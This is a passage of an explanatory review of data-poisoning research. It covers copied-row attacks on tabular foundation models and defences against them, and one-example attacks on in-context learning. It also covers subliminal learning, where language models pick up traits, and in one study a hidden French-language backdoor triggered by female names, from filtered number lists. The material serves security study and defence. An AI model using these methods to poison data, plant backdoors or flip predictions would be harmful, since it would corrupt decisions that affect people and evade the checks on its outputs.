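In TabICL, the context helps determine the new row's vector, much as the support set does in Simple CNAPs but not in a prototypical network. Even allowing for this, the nearest-average rule describes TabICL only roughly, since after one copy about a quarter of the flipped targets were still closer to the average of their true class.

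Alparslan could read TabPFN's votes directly. The next table shows the average vote shares for flipped predictions. The first column covers the targets that one copy went on to flip.

| Source of the votes | No attack | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-label copies | – | 31% | 72% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 11% | 45% | 24% |
| Rows with the true label | 89% | 23% | 4% |

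A single copy usually got more weight than any other row, but seldom a majority. It also drew the target towards the genuine rows of the wrong class, whose share of the vote quadrupled. Together, the copy and those rows outvoted the rest. Three copies usually had a majority by themselves.

Alparslan didn't intervene inside the models, so these observations don't give a causal account. They do show that an attacker who thought of TabPFN as a fixed weighted vote would underestimate the effect one row can have.

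### Protecting the context

Alparslan argues that random forests and CatBoost share this weakness, and that only the timing is new. A poison row affects an ordinary classifier only once someone retrains it. If a foundation model takes its context from a table in daily use, a new row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. A clerk who records loan outcomes could add a copy of their own application marked "repaid", apply, and then remove the copy.

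The study recommends three established protections. The first is access control. The operator should treat permission to write to the table as permission to change predictions, and give it only to people who need to record cases. The operator should apply the same rule to the software that assembles the context.

Traceability means logging the context behind each prediction, including where its rows came from. Without this log, an investigator couldn't reconstruct a decision after the attacker had deleted the poisoned row. The log may also deter insiders, who would know that their poisoned row could be found.

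The third protection, validation, checks the context before every prediction. Searching it for exact duplicates of the new row caught every attack in the experiment. This check also flagged about 2% of ordinary rows on average, and 29% in one dataset of mammography results, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

This check would miss a copy with one slightly altered value. Alparslan chose exact copies partly because they are conspicuous, and did not test how well near-copies work. An attacker with the model's weights might also construct a row that looks unrelated to the target but has a vector inside the model similar to the target's. That would make much better use of the downloaded weights, but Alparslan leaves it to future work.

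### Poisons designed around the model's mechanism

Biloš and colleagues did use their knowledge of how the models work, but to lower overall accuracy rather than flip a chosen prediction. If a model classifies by similarity to the context rows, mislabelling the rows closest on average to the others should do a lot of harm. Replacing each value with its rank in the column should also reduce accuracy, because it discards the original distances between rows.

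They applied the same changes to the training data of XGBoost and an ordinary neural network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 24 datasets.

| Change to the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on the most central rows | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
| Values replaced by ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −7.6 | −4.3 |
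| Wrong-label row at the centre of a class | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Biloš and colleagues conclude that the first two attacks exploit the way the foundation models make predictions, because both harmed those models more than they harmed the neural network. But XGBoost lost more accuracy than either foundation model when the central rows were mislabelled, and nearly as much as TabPFNv2 when ranks replaced the values, which weakens this conclusion. These poisons may have transferred because they would damage many kinds of learner.

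The foundation models also differ from one another. Mitra, a third model in the study, lost only 0.4 points to the rank attack because it converts values in a similar way before using them. An attacker who knew only that the victim used "a tabular foundation model" could easily choose an attack that has almost no effect.

The last row of the table contrasts with Alparslan's experiment. A mislabelled data row at the centre of a class barely affects average accuracy, but one placed on top of a chosen target often flips the prediction for that target.

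### Transfer between tabular models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more directly, but with test-time attacks. The attacker changes the row to be classified but does not change the context, so the results are only indirect evidence about poisoning.

The following table shows the share of rows in the positive class, such as phishing addresses, that TabPFNv2 still classified correctly under attacks computed on different models. VIME is a neural network for tabular data.

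| Attack computed on | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60% | 97% | 71% |
| TabPFNv2 itself | 9% | 25% | 31% |
| TabICL | 26% | 68% | 46% |
| XGBoost | 29% | 63% | 50% |
| VIME | 10% | 90% | 58% |

TabICL was not consistently the best surrogate for TabPFNv2, even though the two models work in a similar way. VIME was almost as good a surrogate as TabPFNv2 itself on the loan data, but it was nearly useless on phishing addresses.

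Djilani and colleagues also tested attackers who had the right model but not the exact context. TabPFNv2's accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker had the exact context of loans, to 33% with a different sample of the same kind of loans, and to 46% with a random tenth of the real context. The paper states that the different sample was more effective than the exact context, but its own figures show the opposite. For intensive-care patients, the three results were much closer, at 31%, 35% and 37%. An attacker who has the weights can therefore still do less damage without the exact data.

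### One altered example, and a different random seed

The clearest evidence that an attacker may need the victim's exact weights comes from simpler models. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that learn linear regression in context, predicting a number instead of a class. It proves that an attacker can make a single-layer linear transformer output any number they choose by replacing one example.

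Earlier research had shown that such a model performs one step of gradient descent on its examples. With one feature, its prediction for a new input x is

s(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃)x,

where s is a constant fixed in pretraining. Suppose s is 1/14 and the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), so that y is always twice x. The sum is 28, and the prediction for x = 2 is 4, which is correct.

An attacker who wants the answer −10 needs the sum to be −70, and can get it by changing the first example from (1, 2) to (−48, 2). To find −48, the attacker had to know s, the other examples and the new input.

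Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, also predicts 4 from the clean examples. It divides the sum by the total of the squared inputs, which is 14 before the attack and 2,317 after it. Its prediction after the attack is about −0.06, which is wrong but is not the number the attacker wanted.

Anwar and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger transformers built like the language model GPT-2. Attacks computed with the formula for the linear transformer caused large errors in these models but did not produce the output the attacker chose. Attacks computed directly on a GPT-2-style model did produce that output, often by altering the features of one of its 40 examples.

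The next attacks targeted models with the same architecture and training recipe but a different random seed. The attacks transferred quite well between models of three or six layers, but progressively worse as the models got larger. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, so an attacker could not have told from their accuracy that they would respond differently to the poison.

These transformers learned only synthetic linear regression, and none of these studies tested poisons across separately trained copies of TabPFN or TabICL. An attacker who downloaded TabPFN's published weights would have the model itself, but if the result carries over, a copy retrained from the published recipe would be a poor surrogate for it. Alparslan's copied rows avoid this problem because they don't depend on any model's weights.

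## Language models that share a starting point with the source of their data

A retrained copy of a model can be a poor surrogate because it started from different random weights. With language models, attacker and victim often start from the same weights, because both can download the same base model, a pretrained model that others adapt. Text from one adapted copy can then change another that is trained on it, in ways that nobody would expect from reading the text.

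Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. A student model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, the teacher is a base model instructed to love owls. Researchers ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on thousands of the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal.

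Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The student answered "cat" 91.1% of the time, up from 3.1% before training. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, answered "cat" 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the change.

### A poison with nothing to find

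Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that subliminal learning could happen by accident or serve as a form of data poisoning. A careful reader could in principle find the poisoned documents that plant a backdoor in pretraining, because they contain both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, whereas a list of numbers used for subliminal learning contains neither. The subliminal attacker relies on the victim starting from the same base model as the model that generated the numbers, much as a few-shot attacker relies on having the victim's meta-learner.

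The trait can be a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the teachers' number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. Neither group answered in French on other prompts.

These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which an attacker who only plants text cannot supply. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the lists alone, using a different kind of teacher, the rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%, and this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The student also trained only on the teacher's lists, whereas a poisoner usually controls a small share of the data. This is a far less efficient way to plant a backdoor than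 using a visible trigger.

### What a shared start guarantees

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short version of Cloud and colleagues' explanation. The student starts at the base model's weights, θ₀, and the teacher is at θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change that gave it the trait. Let J be the Jacobian at θ₀, the matrix that describes how each output on the training data changes with each weight. When Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.

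The student trains to imitate the teacher's outputs. If its loss is half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, one step of gradient descent with step size α changes its weights by approximately

δ = αJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀδ = αΔᵀJᵀJΔ = α‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. The inner product is zero only if JΔ is zero, which means the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates.

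Suppose the teacher acquired a trait through one small step of gradient descent on some loss L, such as the loss on sentences praising owls. Δ then points in the direction that lowers L fastest. The student's step has a non-negative inner product with Δ, so to a first approximation it also lowers L or leaves it unchanged, even if the data the student imitates has nothing to do with owls.

Suppose a model has two weights and produces one output on the imitation data, with J = (1, 1) and Δ = (3, −1). The teacher's output is higher than the student's by 3 − 1 = 2. With α = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 2 × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's change and Δ is still positive (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4).

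A student with a different starting point has its own Jacobian K, and its outputs may differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. If r is that extra difference, the student's step is αKᵀ(JΔ + r), and its inner product with Δ is

α(KΔ)ᵀ(JΔ + r),

which can be positive or negative. In the example, if r = 0 and K = (−1, 1), the student's weights change by (−0.2, 0.2) and the inner product is −0.8. This student moves away from the teacher's change while learning to imitate its output.

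Even a positive result would mean little here, because the same weight can have different functions in two networks. If the networks differ in size, Δ cannot be applied to the student's weights. The argument gives no reason to expect transfer between different models, though it does not prove that transfer fails.

### From one step to a whole training run

The guarantee covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that later steps start from different weights, and the theory does not ensure that they stay aligned with the trait.

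Li and colleagues followed the alignment in a small network that classified handwritten digits and had some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher classified 75% of real digits correctly, while one with different starting weights classified 9.5% correctly, about the rate of random guessing. The first student's individual training steps were noisy, but on the whole they kept moving it in a direction that improved its digit classification.

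A student that shares its teacher's starting weights does not always pick up the teacher's other behavior. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, while still classifying handwritten digits correctly. They then trained students with the same starting weights to imitate only the teachers' outputs for digits. The student confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher in a very narrow network, but almost never in small convolutional networks. Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the relevant part of Δ shows up in the digit outputs. They also found that transfer weakened when a teacher had moved very far from the shared start, because the approximation by JΔ is then no longer accurate.

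### Varying what the two models share

"Shared starting point" can mean two things for a language model. The derivation assumes that teacher and student have the same weights when fine-tuning begins, so both must come from the same pretrained model. It does not cover models that began pretraining from the same random weights but diverged because they saw different text, or the same text in a different order.

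In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested both kinds of sharing. They used Pythia, a family of small research models that includes versions with different random initial weights, different orders of the training data, or both. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number lists, and measured how likely the students were to complete sentences such as "My ideal animal is the" with that animal. They also tested billion-parameter versions of OLMo trained on three different collections of text.

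Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different random weights, had started from the same ones, so they retrained two models themselves.

For each pair of base models, the experiments used several teachers and at least 30 combinations of student training settings. They also included control students, trained with the same settings on numbers from the unbiased base model. An exceedance is a student whose probability for the target animal is higher than that of every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. With no transfer, exceedances would rarely make up more than about 2–6% of students, depending on the comparison.

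The table shows the share of exceedances and how far the exceeding students were above the control with the same settings, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student shared | Exceedances | Median rise among exceedances | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
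| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Random starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Text collection only | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across kinds of model** | | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would explain, so the teacher and student do not need to share a pretrained model, starting weights, data order, text collection, size or architecture. But the effect was much larger and more reliable when they came from the same pretrained model. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the effect an attacker should expect from a typical run.

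The mix of animals exaggerates the fall in the Pythia medians, because preferences for dogs generally transferred most strongly and dogs accounted for 55% of the runs with shared random weights but 25% of those that shared neither property. For dogs alone, the median fell from 49.0 points with the same model to 10.4 with shared random weights and 5.6 with neither. Tang and colleagues also compared runs with the same student settings and found that sharing random weights still gave significantly stronger transfer than sharing neither property. Sharing only the data order did not significantly increase average transfer.

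In OLMo, shared random weights made no detectable difference. Models that shared the text collection had the highest figures of the three mismatched conditions, but the three did not differ significantly. The OLMo tests covered only one animal, elephants, and a few pairs of models, so they could have missed a modest effect.

### Studies that find no transfer between base models

Other researchers have looked for transfer between different models and found none. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers. Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 answers that named the teacher's animal, with the untrained student's rate in brackets.

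| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

They also trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a preference for cats. The change in these students' preference for cats ranged from a fall of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.7, compared with a rise of 65.7 points when the student was the same model as the teacher.

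Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill instead of a preference. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters and trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. In the most successful version of the experiment, the letter-counting accuracy of students from the same base model rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student based on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of models, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

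Blank and colleagues explain the failures by how models represent concepts. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as "cat" roughly corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. They found that instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, in that direction, and that the student learns a similar vector. The vector makes the teacher mention cats more often, but it also changes unrelated outputs, such as which numbers the teacher chooses. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not these other changes.

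Another model represents cats in a different direction, with different side effects, so a student built on it cannot pick up the cat trait from the numbers. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding a model's own steering vector for a trait while the model predicted text from a teacher with that trait. The vector reliably improved predictions when the teacher was the same model, but OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

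Hadley and Gultepe go further and argue that transfer requires shared initialisation. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. This supports the idea that accidental features of the weights carry the signal. But because the teacher and student always shared the same noise, the experiment does not test what happens when their starting weights differ.

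*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) also states that teacher and student must share a base model. It cites Cloud and colleagues, and its experiments use a single base model. Tang and colleagues' results show that a shared base model is not strictly required. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

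### Models, data or measures?

Tang and colleagues read the animal's probability directly from the model, which reveals changes too small to show up in a few answers. Blank and colleagues instead counted answers, but with 5,000 per student they could probably have seen a rise of one percentage point for cats, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain their result.

The choice of baseline may matter more. Four of the six rates in Blank and colleagues' table were well below the untrained student's. Training on another model's numbers may lower these rates whatever the teacher's preference, which could hide a small transfer. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each student with a control that had also trained on numbers. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar control and still found no transfer, but they tested a skill, which may be harder to pass on than a preference.

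Tang and colleagues also searched much more widely, testing whether any combination of teacher and settings led to transfer. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students were exceedances. If each of Blank and colleagues' six tests had an independent 14% chance of success, all six would fail about 40% of the time. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at modelling ordinary language, which a victim might notice. OLMo students showed hardly any such damage.

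Both studies of animal preferences used lists of numbers, but the signal in those lists may differ between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Between copies of the same model, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

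Pythia models can influence one another, perhaps partly because signals that survive as plain frequencies are easier for a different model to pick up. However, frequencies carried less of the signal in OLMo, yet exceedances were more common between different OLMo models than between different Pythia models.

The form of the data makes a clearer difference. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in ordinary text. Every student in the main Pythia comparison then showed the teacher's preference more than its control did, and pairs from the same pretrained model had no consistent advantage. The probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animal. In a version that kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation eliminated almost all the transfer from a smaller Pythia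 model to a larger one. A student trained on probabilities can therefore learn the preference fairly directly, while a student trained only on numbers the teacher generated depends more on starting from the same weights as the teacher. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text.

Differences between the models remain a plausible explanation. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed results come from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and none of their models had learned to follow instructions. Blank and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, most of them much larger, and so did Dubiński and colleagues. Nobody has yet applied both kinds of measurement to the same pairs of models, so it is hard to tell how much model size, instruction tuning and method each contribute. The studies agree, though, that a different base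 model makes the effect much weaker or removes it, which matters in practice to an attacker who can supply only text.

### Other parts of the victim's training

An attacker who has the right base model may still need to make assumptions about how the victim fine-tunes it. Most of these experiments used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of new ones. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning of animal preferences when they fine-tuned all the weights or replaced the Adam optimiser with plain SGD.

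Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M when they retrained all the weights with SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needed. Transfer therefore doesn't require adapters or Adam, but a victim using other settings might still escape it, particularly with a larger model.

The exact version of the base model also matters, but matching it does not always produce the strongest effect. Tang and colleagues took copies of Pythia-160M from different points in its pretraining and paired them as teachers and students. Numbers from teachers based on the 85,000-step copy affected later copies more than the 85,000-step copy, even though only the 85,000-step copy had the same starting weights as the teacher. This is consistent with the shared-start argument, which establishes the direction of the student's first step but not the size of the final effect.
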